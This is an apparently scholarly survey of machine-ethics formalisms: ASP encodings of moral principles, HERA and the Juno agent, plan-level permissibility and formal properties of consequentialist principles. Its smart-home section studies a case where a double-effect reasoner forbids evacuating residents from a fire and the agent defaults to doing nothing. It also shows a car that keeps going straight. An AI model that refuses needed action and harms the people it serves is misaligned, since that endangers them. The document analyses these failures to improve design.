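Here E1 is the worst consequence of action A1, and E2 is the worst consequence of a different action A2. The rule forbids A1 if E1 has a lower weight than E2. The principle suits an agent who expects bad luck, since it compares actions as if each were sure to have its worst consequence.

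The ban on killing is an example of a code of conduct:

`imp(conduct,A) :- act(A), cons(S,A,T,kill(N,G)).`

`cons(S,A,T,E)` means that event E is a consequence of action A, which the agent performed at time T in simulation S. The rule forbids any action that leads to the killing of N members of a group G. It does not take the size of N into account, so it forbids an action that kills one person just as it forbids one that kills thirty.

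Double effect needs three rules, shown here without the labels for simulations, times, people and values:

```
imp(dde1,A) :- act(A), bad(A).
imp(dde2,A) :- act(A), cons(A,E1), cons(E1,E2),
               bad(E1), good(E2).
imp(dde3,A) :- imp(benefitsCosts,A).
```

The `dde1` rule forbids an action that is bad in itself. The `dde2` rule forbids an action that leads to a bad event which leads to a good one. Berreby and colleagues equate using an event as a means with intending it, although philosophers usually list "do not intend the harm" and "do not use the harm as a means" as separate conditions. The `dde3` rule is meant to forbid an action whose bad effects outweigh its good ones.

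The table describes all eight principles and gives the published verdicts, first with helpfulness as the Good and then with the right to life.

| Principle | Forbids an action if | Permitted (helpfulness) | Permitted (right to life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | it has bad consequences and no good ones | all three | all three |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another action's | Alpha | Alpha |
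| Benefits against costs | its score is below zero | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | another action scores higher | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | it falls under a rule whose instances total less than zero | all three | all three |
| Ban on killing | it leads to a killing | none | none |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | it affects people in a way that is not its aim | none | none |
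| Double effect | it is bad in itself, uses a harm as a means, or scores below zero | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

With helpfulness as the Good, Alpha fails the principle of double effect because it kills more people than it cures, and Gamma fails because the deaths supply the organs. Beta kills more people than Alpha, but it cures more than it kills, and the cures don't depend on the deaths.

### Why the act-utilitarian verdict flips

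With the right to life as the Good, killing someone is bad, as before. What changes is the definition of a good event:

```
good(E,X,M) :- effect(E,involves(X)),
               not effect(E,neg(M)), right(M).
```

An event is good with respect to a right if it involves people and does not violate that right. Berreby and colleagues reason that an event involving people either violates a right or does not, so it can't be neutral towards that right. As a result, leaving a patient's condition unchanged is rated as highly as curing them under this definition.

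| Treatment | Score (helpfulness) | Score (right to life) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

If a treatment kills d of the 100 patients, 100 − d survive, and the score is (100 − d) − d, or 100 − 2d. This score doesn't depend on the number of cures, and maximising it is the same as minimising deaths, so Alpha scores highest. The act-utilitarian rule is identical in both versions, and a reader couldn't tell from the name "right to life" that cures no longer matter.

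This encoding would rank a drug that killed 19 patients and cured nobody above Alpha, by 62 to 60. If untreated patients stay as they are, withholding treatment would score 100, more than any of the drugs. With helpfulness as the Good, it would score 0, above Alpha but below Beta and Gamma. Berreby and colleagues do not give the doctor the option of withholding treatment, although a medical ethics committee would ask about it first.

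By 2018 Berreby and colleagues had dropped the rule about survivors, because they no longer thought an event was good just because it didn't violate a right. In the new version, an event is good if it restores what the right protects, and preventing a bad event also counts in an action's favour. If life were the only right and the program left out prevention, the treatments would score −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism would still choose Alpha, but benefits against costs and double effect would forbid all three.

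Bourgne (2023), in *Éthique et causalité*, states the preference explicitly. His sample rule for utilitarianism gives an event that kills N people a utility of −N, so only deaths count. The rule ranks the treatments in the same order as the right-to-life encoding.

### Slips in the printed rules

The `dde3` rule for double effect refers to a principle named `benefitsCosts`, but the rules for that principle use the name `benCosts`. No rule derives `imp(benefitsCosts,A)`, so under negation as failure the proportionality condition would never rule out an action. With helpfulness as the Good, double effect would then permit Alpha, which kills more patients than it cures. The published verdict is that Alpha is impermissible, so the program that produced it presumably used matching names.

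The 2018 version has the same mismatch and a new one. It adds a second value, respect for the dead, but declares it as `respectTDead` and uses it as `respectDead`, so the value as printed would have no effect. Both programs are still valid ASP. Both errors make the agent more permissive, because the principles permit whatever they do not forbid.

The rule-utilitarian sum has a different problem. It adds up facts of the form `ruleCount(R,N)`, which contain a rule R and a score N but not the action scored. Two actions with the same score under the same rule therefore produce the same fact, which the sum appears to count only once. Suppose three treatments fall under one rule and score −10, −10 and 15. The correct total is −5, which forbids all three, but the sum as printed would be 5, which permits them. The published verdicts are unaffected because no two treatments have the same score. Leaving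 the final P out of the weak constraint for deaths is the same mistake, and the 2018 version fixes it by adding the action to the sum. The mistake appears again on Bourgne's slide, where the act-utilitarian sum has no label for the event. The slide is probably shorthand, but a current solver run on it as written would count two events that each killed one person as one death.

The 2017 rule for Kant's formula doesn't capture the formula, though it has no typing error. Kant forbids treating people merely as means, whereas the rule forbids any action with a consequence that involves people and is not the action's aim. In the treatment program, leaving patients unchanged counts as such a consequence, so the rule would forbid a drug that cured 99 patients and left one as before. It would also permit a murder with no side effects if the program listed the victim's death as the murderer's aim.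 The 2018 version counts only people whom an event harms, so it would no longer forbid the drug, but it would still permit the murder. In the 2017 paper, Berreby and colleagues describe their rules as one of many possible translations of the philosophy.

### How much depends on the weights

Setting every weight to 1 means that one death is exactly as bad as one cure is good. That is a strong claim about a disease that most untreated patients apparently survive. The 2018 version lets the programmer weight harms and benefits separately, since many people think doing harm is worse than failing to do good. If a death counts w times as much as a cure, the scores are:

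- Alpha: 15 − 20w
- Beta: 30 − 25w
- Gamma: 50 − 30w

Gamma scores highest when w is below 3.5 and Alpha when it is above 3.5, while Beta never scores highest. The principle of double effect is more sensitive to w because it requires a score of at least zero. Beta is the only treatment it permits at w = 1, and Beta fails once w exceeds 1.2. A doctor who considered a death a quarter worse than a missed cure would therefore have no permissible treatment under this principle.

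Adding a value can have just as large an effect. When Berreby and colleagues include respect for the dead, each organ taken from a dead patient counts against Gamma. A weight of 1 lowers Gamma's score from 20 to −10, and act utilitarianism chooses Beta. Any weight above a half would change the choice. A weight of 1 makes taking an organ from a dead patient as bad as killing that patient, which hardly anyone believes.

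It also changes the rule-utilitarian verdict on Beta, which involves no transplants. In the 2018 version, Beta and Gamma both fall under a rule about experimental treatments, because both have had clinical tests, while Alpha falls under a rule against supporting animal experiments. The scores for Beta and Gamma now add up to −5 instead of 25, so the principle forbids both. Alpha, the only treatment under its rule, scores −5 and is also forbidden, so the doctor again has no permissible treatment.

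The framework also allows different weights for different people. Berreby and colleagues suggest that saving children might matter more than saving adults, and that harming healthy people might matter more than harming patients in decline. German law would rule out weights like these in a self-driving car.

They accept that assigning weights is difficult and present their method as only an introduction to the many ways of doing it. They defend it by noting that the weights are explicit and kept in a separate part of the program, so people can replace them, keep everything else fixed and see what changes. This addresses the worry about hidden values well, but it does not help a hospital decide which weights to use.

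The rule that made survivors count as good matters as much as the weights, and so does the way the programmer divides deaths into events. In 2017, all twenty deaths from Alpha formed one event, so the principle of least bad consequence compared 20, 25 and 30 deaths and selected Alpha. In 2018, the program divides the patients into groups of five, and each group dies in a separate event. The worst event is then equally bad for every treatment, so the principle permits all three. Berreby and colleagues had to add a second version of the principle, which totals the harm first, to select Alpha again.

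The principles also disagree with one another, and no choice of weights inside the model of the Good can resolve their disagreement. Bourgne describes an approach in which the agent treats several theories as credible, gives each a weight and combines their evaluations, but the designers would then have to justify those weights too.

### The collision example under the eight principles

The verdicts for the car that cannot stop depend on what the theory of the Good counts. If only deaths count, going straight on scores −2 and each turn scores −1. Four people are involved, so if survivors count as good, as in the 2017 right-to-life encoding, going straight on scores 0 and each turn scores 2. If averting a death counts as good, as in 2018, going straight on scores −2 and each turn scores 1, because it kills one person but saves two.

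In the table, the deaths of A and B count as one event, all three options fall under one rule for rule utilitarianism, and double effect is applied with the corrected name.

| Principle | Permitted if only deaths count | Permitted if survivors count | Permitted if averted deaths count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | none | all three | left, right |
| Least bad consequence | left, right | left, right | left, right |
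| Benefits against costs | none | all three | left, right |
| Act utilitarianism | left, right | left, right | left, right |
| Rule utilitarianism | none | all three | all three |
| Ban on killing | none | none | none |
| Kant's formula | none | none | none |
| Double effect | none | all three | left, right |

Only act utilitarianism and least bad consequence forbid going straight on and permit both turns under every theory of the Good. The ban on killing and Kant's formula always forbid all three options, which leaves the car without an instruction. The other four principles can forbid everything or permit everything, depending on the theory of the Good. No principle distinguishes C from D.

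Under the principles of double effect and benefits against costs, counting survivors means that every uninvolved person the programmer lists as a survivor raises the score of every option. With enough onlookers listed, both principles would permit the car to kill A and B even if it could have stopped.

The results also depend on whether the programmer makes a death an effect of the action itself or of a later event. The six-line ASP program for this example makes C's death a direct effect of choosing to steer left. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, warn against this shortcut, because an action with a death among its own effects counts as bad in itself. The `dde1` rule for double effect would then forbid all three options, as if steering were the same as shooting someone. To avoid this, the programmer has to let steering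 change only the car's direction and make the collision a separate automatic event.

Going straight on is harder to encode. The table assumes that holding the wheel straight is an action that keeps the car on course for A and B. If the programmer instead writes it as an action with no effects, it causes nothing in the causal model and scores 0. The ban on killing would then permit going straight on and forbid both turns. If only deaths count, act utilitarianism would also favour going straight on, even though this kills two people, because the program does not attribute their deaths to the car.

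### What counts as causing a death

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, address this by treating omissions as events. An omission occurs when an agent could perform an action and does not. It does not change the simulated world, but in the causal analysis it has the opposite effects to the action. Steering left would take the car off its course towards A and B, so omitting to steer left keeps the car on that course and so causes their deaths. The program names omissions separately from actions, so a principle can still rank letting people die as less serious than killing them.

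The framework also distinguishes causing an outcome from enabling someone else's choice. If John harms Sam, he causes the harm. If he tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John only enables Pat's action, since Pat could have decided not to. Legal philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice like John also causes the harm. Adding one rule to the framework switches it from one view to the other.

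Preventing is the counterpart of causing for outcomes that do not happen. Berreby and colleagues had defined it in their 2015 trolley program, but the 2017 framework left it out. An action prevents an event if it removes one of the event's preconditions, the other preconditions hold, and the event does not occur. Without prevention, a program cannot credit Hank with saving five people, because their survival is only the absence of a crash. The 2018 French version includes prevention and gives the expected contrast in a trolley case where the switch kills two people and the push kills one. Act utilitarianism permits only the push, while double effect permits only the switch.

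Causing an outcome does not settle how responsible someone is for it. The 2018 causality paper therefore tests each causal link with four questions:

- If the agent had chosen otherwise and everyone else had acted the same, would the outcome have been different?
- Was this choice the only one that could have led to the outcome?
- Would the outcome have been unavoidable without the choice?
- Did the choice make the outcome unavoidable?

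A cook who lights an oven and leaves makes a fire unavoidable if the cook knows that nobody else can come in to turn it off, but not if the cook expects the next baker to do so, even if the baker doesn't show up. The program answers the questions by reversing the agents' choices to build a tree of simulations.

If the car steers left, C's death was avoidable, which on this account increases the car's responsibility for it. But somebody would have died whatever the car chose. The four questions concern single events, so they do not cover this mitigating fact unless the programmer adds an event for "someone dies".

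Berreby and colleagues left for future work cases in which a harm has more causes than it needs. In Bourgne's example, three factories each pour 60 litres of waste into a river, which becomes toxic above 100 litres. Under the usual legal test, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. If any one factory had poured nothing, the river would still have received 120 litres, so under this test none of them caused the harm.

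Sarmiento and colleagues replace it with legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Any two of the factories were sufficient, and each factory was necessary to such a pair, so all three are causes.

Sarmiento and colleagues' program starts from the fact that needs explaining and finds a minimal set of facts sufficient for it. It traces each of these back to the event that last made it true. If that event was automatic, the program repeats the search for whatever triggered it, until it reaches an agent's action. In their example, a man is strapped into an electric circuit with three parallel switches, and closing any one of them gives him a shock once the power is on. The first switch starts closed, but someone opens it as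 another person closes the second. Then two others close the third switch and turn on the power. The program identifies closing the second switch, closing the third and turning on the power as causes, and correctly excludes the fact that the first switch was once closed. They proved that their translation into ASP finds exactly the causes that meet the definition.

The choice of causal test can change the verdict on a treatment. Suppose that Gamma killed 31 patients instead of 30 and still cured 50, that its score stayed positive, and that any organ would suit any recipient. If any one of the dead had lived, a spare organ would have replaced theirs. Under the usual legal test, no single death would then count as a means to a cure, so double effect would permit Gamma. Under both the NESS test and the simpler causal rules of 2017, the 30 deaths that actually supplied the organs would still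 count as means, so Gamma would remain forbidden.

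## A smart home that would not evacuate

Berreby and colleagues' program identifies a harmful means by tracing cause and effect forward from the action. HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, is a software library that instead tests whether the good result would still have happened without the harm. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, gave it several ethical principles because an action that passes all of them may be acceptable to more people, and because a robot can hesitate and ask a human when the principles disagree.

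Lindner and Bentzen later worked with other researchers to rebuild HERA inside a verifiable agent, which they used to model a smart home. In one scenario, the house is on fire at night and the residents need the lights on to find their way out. The double-effect reasoner forbade the evacuation because the lights use electricity.

### Causal agency models

HERA needs a causal agency model of each decision, which has these parts:

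- **Actions** that the agent can choose.
- **Background facts**, such as whether there is a fire. (The 2017 paper leaves these out, but the smart home needs them.)
- **Consequences**, each with one **mechanism** that determines when it is true. For example, `people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight` means that people can see if the lights are on or it is day.
- **Utilities**, which are numbers for how good or bad the actions and consequences are.
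- **Intentions**, which record the consequences each action is supposed to achieve.

The mechanisms must not form a circle, so the background facts and the choice of action together determine every consequence.

HERA defines causation with a but-for test. In a given option, y is a but-for cause of z, written y ⇝ z, when both are true and z would become false if y were false. Like Pereira and Saptawijaya's QUALM, the program checks this by intervention. It sets y to false and recalculates everything that depends on y.

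Hank's trolley case has two mechanisms, where `¬` means "not":

```
one_dies := throw
five_die := ¬throw
```

The utilities are −1 for `one_dies`, −5 for `five_die`, and 1 and 5 for their respective negations. Hank intends `¬five_die` when he throws the switch. Standing by is a separate action that appears in no mechanism, so in HERA it never causes anything, although it can let harm happen.

### Three principles as formulas

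Under the utilitarian principle, an option w is permissible if

u(w) ≥ u(w′) for every available option w′,

where u(w) adds up the utilities of everything that holds under w. Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and standing by scores 1 − 5 = −4, so Hank must throw it.

The Pareto principle, named after the economist's idea of an improvement that makes nothing worse, permits every option that no other option dominates. Option v dominates option w if

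Good(w) ⊆ Good(v) and Bad(v) ⊆ Bad(w),

and the two options differ in at least one of these sets. In words, v has all of w's good consequences and no bad ones that w lacks. Throwing the switch kills a man who would otherwise live, and standing by kills five who would otherwise live. Neither option dominates the other, so the principle permits both.

Double effect permits an action a if it meets five conditions:

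1. u(a) ≥ 0.
2. u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. u(c) > 0 for at least one intended consequence c.
4. There is no c ⇝ d with u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0.
5. The utilities of the consequences that a causes add up to more than 0.

Throwing the switch has a utility of 0, and its intended consequence, the survival of the five, has a utility of 5. As in QUALM's version of the case, the death is not a means to saving them. The total utility, including the death, is 4, and the action passes.

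The paper gives two different verdicts on standing by, and its formulas imply a third. The results table marks double effect as not applicable, the text describes standing by as permissible, and the formulas forbid it because it has no good intended consequence. The inconsistency would matter little for Hank, who has another permissible option, but it matters for an agent that stands by whenever no other action is permissible.

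### Juno and its default

Dennis and colleagues built such an agent, called Juno, by putting HERA's reasoner inside a BDI agent. In each cycle, Juno updates its beliefs, adjusts its ethical model to the context and passes the model to the reasoner, which returns the permissible actions. Juno then executes one of them, or selects `do_nothing` if there are none. This design guarantees that Juno performs only actions the reasoner has found permissible, except for `do_nothing`.

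In Ethan, exactly one context applied at a time, whereas several can apply at once in Juno. Each context has a condition and a set of changes to a default model. For example, leaving the house normally has a small penalty, which becomes 0 in a fire. If two contexts can overlap, they must give the same value to anything they both set. If the night context sets the penalty for waking the residents to 1, the fire context cannot set it to 0 unless the designer restricts the night context to nights without a fire.

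The case study used two ethical theories. The utilitarian house switches on the games console whenever noisy children are disturbing a parent. The Kantian house can use someone as a means only if that person also benefits from one of the action's goals. It switches on the console if the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, since the children benefit from the presents, but not if the parent wants to watch television. This rule can only veto actions, not rank the ones it permits. On a quiet evening it would permit both an evacuation and turning on the lights, so Dennis and colleagues used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions.

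They then used the model checker AJPF to prove a safety property for both houses:

`□(B(fire) ⟹ ♢D(evacuate))`

At all times (`□`), if the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually (`♢`) attempt to evacuate the house. The property requires only an attempt, so an agent that tried to evacuate people in the dark would satisfy it even if nobody found the door.

The paper has no such result for double effect. Dennis and Fisher later reported that the Juno team had run into the evacuation problem and could not agree on how to resolve it. The team included Martin Mose Bentzen, whose formalisation of double effect Juno uses.

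### Tracing the five conditions

Dennis and Fisher print a simplified version of the model. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Put into words, the mechanisms are:

| Consequence | When it is true |
|---|---|
| `lights_on` | The house has switched on the lights. |
| `people_can_see` | The lights are on or it is day. |
| `people_leave_house` | The house attempts an evacuation and the residents can see. |
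| `people_are_safe` | The residents get out, or `danger_in_house` is false. |

The lights being on has a utility of −1, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is `lights_on`, and the intended consequence of the evacuation attempt is `people_leave_house`.

The model needs a mechanism for `danger_in_house`. Without one, a program that treated the danger as false would conclude that people are safe inside a burning house. Dennis's 2021 slides include the missing mechanism, in which a fire causes danger. The formal definition also allows only one action per option, which would mean nobody could ever leave at night, but the text explicitly allows both actions together.

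With the danger added and every unlisted utility set to 0, the option of doing both at night has these results:

- Condition 1 holds, because neither action is bad in itself.
- Condition 2 fails, because the model lists `lights_on` as intended and its utility is −1.
- Condition 3 also fails. The intended consequences have utilities of −1 and 0, and the model does not list `people_are_safe` as intended.
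- Condition 4 fails because `lights_on` ⇝ `people_are_safe`. If the lights are off, people can't see, so they stay in the burning house.
- Condition 5 holds, since −1 + 10 = 9.

Dennis and Fisher blame only condition 4 for the home's failure to evacuate. They had not appreciated that a negative consequence is impermissible if it is the means to a positive one. Condition 4 does forbid the evacuation, but in the model as printed, either of the other two failed conditions would be enough on its own.

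Condition 3 would also prevent an evacuation at noon. The house does not need the lights in daylight, so conditions 2 and 4 hold. But the only intended consequence, people leaving, has a utility of 0, so no good consequence is intended. A designer who accepted the explanation about the lights would not expect this result.

The other three options at night fail too. Turning on the lights alone carries a penalty of 1 and saves nobody, attempting an evacuation in the dark achieves nothing, and doing neither has no good intended consequence. Because no option is permissible, Juno's cycle would select `do_nothing` and leave the residents in the fire.

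Two of the printed formulas are also stricter than their descriptions. The text for condition 2 requires intended consequences to have utility of at least zero, but the formula has `u(c) > 0`, which would also reject neutral ones. The formula for condition 4 lets a negative consequence cause only other negative consequences, so the lights would fail the condition merely for allowing people to see.

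### Testing the repair

Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, giving `lights_on` a utility of 0 and adding `electricity_used := lights_on` with a utility of −1. In this model, using electricity doesn't cause anyone to be safe, so it is a side effect. The 2021 paper on Juno already included an example that assigned the negative utility to the electricity.

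The table shows what happens to the night-time evacuation, using condition 2 as the text describes it. In the last column, the model also lists safety as an intended consequence of both actions.

| Condition | Printed model | Cost moved | Cost moved and safety intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions not bad in themselves | holds | holds | holds |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | fails | holds | holds |
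| 3. Something good intended | fails | fails | holds |
| 4. No harm as a means | fails | holds | holds |
| 5. Positive total | holds (9) | holds (9) | holds (9) |

The proposed repair is therefore not enough for the printed model, although the full model may already list safety as intended. A rule in the 2021 paper could also supply the intentions. The paper introduced it because users found it hard to specify the goal of every action. Under that rule, a consequence is a goal of an action if the action causes it and it is one of the system's goals. If safety is the system's only goal, then safety is a goal of both actions and having the lights on is a goal of neither, which would fix conditions 2 and 3.

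Moving the cost to electricity use doesn't work if the designer orders the mechanisms as in a real lamp, where the current produces the light. Turning on the lights then uses electricity, and the electricity lights the lamp, so using electricity becomes a means to safety and condition 4 fails again. Putting the cost on a further effect of using electricity, such as the bill or the emissions, would avoid this.

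The same kind of edit, moving the negative utility from the collision to the man's death, would also let Ian shove the man off the footbridge. This is the problem of closeness from the trolley programs. Nobody objects to the edit for the electricity bill, but the logic cannot distinguish the two cases.

A better repair might be to separate harms from costs. HERA counts anything with a negative utility as bad, and condition 4 ignores the amount, so a cost of 0.001 would block the evacuation just as a death would. The philosophical doctrine was meant for grave harms such as killing. If condition 4 applied only to harms to people, the electricity would still count in the total under condition 5 but could not rule out an action by itself.

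*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, a 2018 poster by Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, already contained a harmless form of the problem. In its example, a house could switch on a video game to keep a child quiet. Playing is slightly bad for the child and is the means to the quiet, so the principle of double effect favours doing nothing. Few people would object to that, and a stakeholder who had seen only this example could have approved the principle for the whole house.

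### What approval can miss

Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against treating a signed-off encoding as correct. A resident could read every line of the model and agree with it: lights use power, people need to see to get out, and safety is worth ten times as much as the electricity. Translating the mechanisms into English would make them easier to read, but someone would still have to work through the conditions to find the verdict. The case supports this argument more strongly than Dennis and Fisher suggest, because their diagnosis accounts for only one of the three failures in the model they print.

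Their two kinds of property give different results here. A proof that the program applies its principle correctly would succeed, because the five conditions forbid the evacuation, but a check that the house always evacuates in a fire would fail. Dennis and Fisher compare this difference with the engineering distinction between verification, which tests whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which tests whether it is the right system to build.

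A model checker is useful for the second kind because it returns a counterexample when a property fails. For the house, the counterexample would be a fire at night, which the residents could judge without knowing anything about double effect. Stakeholders could then approve behaviour in concrete situations as well as the rules. Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system which learns its users' values should rerun standard scenarios whenever those values change. Someone must still think of the scenario and state the property well, which here means checking that people get out and not only that the house attempts an evacuation.

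The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) raises a related concern, that a person has to build HERA's causal models and the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this and partly address it by having the robot consider several models and assign each a probability. In their example, a robot doesn't know whether baking cakes or killing people is good. It starts with a 50% belief that killing is permissible under the utilitarian principle. After it observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death, that belief falls to 20%.

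That method would not have helped the house, because the candidate models it compares differ only in their utilities. The house's model already gave safety a much higher utility than electricity. Its faults were that it attached the negative utility to the wrong event and misclassified which consequences were intended.

### Whole plans

Getting people out of the house takes two steps. The first, turning on the lights, looks bad by itself because it lowers utility by 1 and saves nobody. For this reason, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel extend HERA's approach to sequences of actions in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. Under their utilitarian principle, a plan's permissibility depends on its final state, so an early loss is acceptable if it leads to a large enough gain.

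Judging a plan by its consequences often requires checking what would have happened without parts of it. Suppose a lamp and a candle both light a room. Removing either one leaves the room lit, so the program has to remove both to show that someone could see only because of the light. But if a plan includes two presses of a toggle switch, removing both leaves the light as it was, so the program has to remove just one to see a difference. The program may therefore have to try removing every combination of effects. A plan with 20 such effects has 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

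| Principle for plans | Forbids a plan if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | it contains an action that is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would avoid a harm | co-NP-complete |
| No instrumental harm | a harm is a means to its goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it fails the plan version of the five conditions | co-NP-complete |
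| Utilitarian | some reachable state has a higher utility | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | any other plan would avoid one of its harms | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the deontological principle, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for co-NP-complete problems. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder, because the program has to consider other plans as well as parts of the one being checked. These are worst-case results, but a house with two actions is easy to check under any principle.

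The plan version of double effect uses the agent's goal in place of a list of intentions. It would still forbid turning on the lights and evacuating if the harm is that the lights are on. However, only harms that remain in the final state count. If the house also turns the lights off once everyone is out, no harm remains and the plan is permissible.

This gives the right verdict for the fire, but it would also permit hurting someone as a means if the person recovered before the plan ended. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel mention that a modeller can add facts that permanently record a harm. That works for the do-no-harm principle, but not for the ban on harmful means, because the record of a harm is not a means to anything.

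### Reasons for a verdict

The house would be easier to correct if it could explain why it did not evacuate. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) derives such explanations from the formula that produced the verdict. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a necessary reason is a minimal condition without which the verdict would have been different.

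They use a trolley case with one person on each track, and the rule that an action must not cause anything bad. The sufficient reason against pulling the lever is that person 2's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Both halves are also necessary, so the program can give the short explanation that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the death of person 2. (The printed definition of "bad" has its inequality reversed, which would make good consequences bad, but the examples use the intended meaning.)

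Short explanations of this kind do not always exist. If pulling the lever kills two people, either death is enough to forbid it, so neither is necessary. Likewise, three conditions fail in the smart home case, and any one failure would forbid the evacuation. In Lindner and Möllney's terms, the ban on harmful means is part of a sufficient reason for the verdict, but the verdict would stand without it. A list of all the sufficient reasons would also have pointed the designers to the intentions.

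Producing that list is slow because the program enumerates every minimal set of facts that could guarantee the verdict. For the one-against-one trolley, explaining a verdict under double effect took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. That delay is acceptable when a designer is testing a model, but it is too long for residents in a fire.

### Which dilemmas people find hard

Causal agency models can also predict which dilemmas people find difficult. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (2017), Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues compare the trolley problem with an overloaded boat. If the crew throws the largest passenger overboard, that passenger dies and three others live. Otherwise all four drown. Throwing the passenger overboard dominates doing nothing because it harms nobody who would otherwise have survived. The utilitarian and Pareto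 principles therefore agree about the boat, but in the trolley problem only the Pareto principle permits doing nothing.

Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find the boat case easier. They recruited 60 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and added a third case with the same structure as the trolley case, in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets. Each participant saw all three pairs of cases and chose the harder decision in each pair, assuming that the aim was to save lives.

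| Pair | Participants who found each harder |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 and 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 and 16 |

The results go in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kuhnert and colleagues report the 38–22 split as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052. The 44–16 split is clearly significant. Participants also rated how much harder their chosen case was on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average ratings did not differ significantly within any pair. The boat was the only case of its type in the experiment, so something else about it could explain why people found it easier.

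### The collision example in HERA

The car that cannot stop resembles the trolley more than the boat, since C and D are safe unless the car turns. HERA's convention that standing by causes nothing also applies to going straight on:

```
a_dies := ¬left ∧ ¬right
b_dies := ¬left ∧ ¬right
c_dies := left
d_dies := right
```

The symbol `∧` means "and", and each death has a utility of −1. Juno's version of condition 5 adds up the utilities of the listed consequences that are true. This model lists only deaths as consequences, so turning left has a total of −1 and no good intended consequence, and it fails conditions 3 and 5. Turning right also fails both conditions, as does going straight on, which has a total of −2.

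To give the car credit for the lives it saves, the programmer has to add them:

```
a_lives := left ∨ right
b_lives := left ∨ right
```

A's survival and B's survival each have a utility of 1 and are listed as intended consequences of either turn, so turning left has a total utility of −1 + 2 = 1. C's death is not a means to saving A and B, because they would live even if C survived. Double effect now permits both turns.

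| Principle | Only deaths entered | Lives saved also entered |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | left, right | left, right |
| Pareto | all three | all three |
| Double effect | none | left, right |

Kuhnert and colleagues considered whether survival should have positive utility, since staying alive doesn't improve on being alive, although escaping danger intuitively does. They left the question open because their findings did not depend on it. This holds for the utilitarian and Pareto principles, which give the same verdicts either way, but not for double effect, which permits the turns only if saving a life is more than half as good as a death is bad. If B is not on the road, each turn saves one life and ends another, so if a life saved is exactly as good as a death is bad, the total utility is 0 and double effect forbids turning.

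If the programmer enters only the deaths, a car running Juno has no permissible action. It therefore selects `do_nothing`, keeps going straight and kills A and B.

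## A rescue robot and the formal properties of ethical principles

Juno did nothing in the fire because no action was permissible under its principle. Only some principles can leave an agent in that position, and a designer can identify them by studying the principles themselves, before modelling any particular house or car. Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, did this for five principles that judge a plan by its consequences. They complain that most researchers base a formal principle on their own intuitions and have no test of whether the formula matches the principle they meant.

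The running example is another fire, which has just started on the top floor of a building full of employees. The one available robot can put out the fire (`extg`), evacuate the employees (`evac`), or set off the alarm and call the fire department (`call`). Employees get injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows until the fire is out.

### Principles as selection functions

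Limarga and colleagues write the example in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change what is true. A situation consists of the facts that hold and the history of actions that led to them. The term `do(a,s)` stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. For each fact that can change, an axiom specifies when it holds next. A simple one for the fire would be:

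`fire(do(a,s)) ↔ fire(s) ∧ a ≠ extg`

The building is on fire after action a if and only if it was on fire before and a is not the action of putting the fire out.

A plan π is a sequence of actions, such as `[evac, extg]`. The robot starts with a list Π of admissible plans, meaning plans that it can carry out and that reach an acceptable goal. An ethical principle is a selection function that takes this list and returns the permissible plans, possibly none. This definition lets us ask how a principle's verdicts change when the list changes.

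Two of the principles need a function g that scores how good a state is. The other three need a set of sentences classed as harmful, with no degrees of harm. In the table, s₀ is the initial state, g(∅) is its score, and g(π) is the score of the state after plan π. "π ⊢ φ" means that φ is true after π, and "π ⊬ φ" means that it is not.

| Principle | Plan π is permissible if | In words |
|---|---|---|
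| Utilitarianism | g(π) ≥ g(π′) for every π′ in Π | no plan ends better |
| Hedonism | g(π) > g(∅) | things end better than they began |
| No new harm | for every harmful φ with s₀ ⊬ φ: π ⊬ φ, or π′ ⊢ φ for every π′ in Π | it ends with no new harm that another plan avoids |
| Remove harm | for every harmful φ with s₀ ⊢ φ: π ⊬ φ, or π′ ⊢ φ for every π′ in Π | it removes every existing harm that some plan removes |
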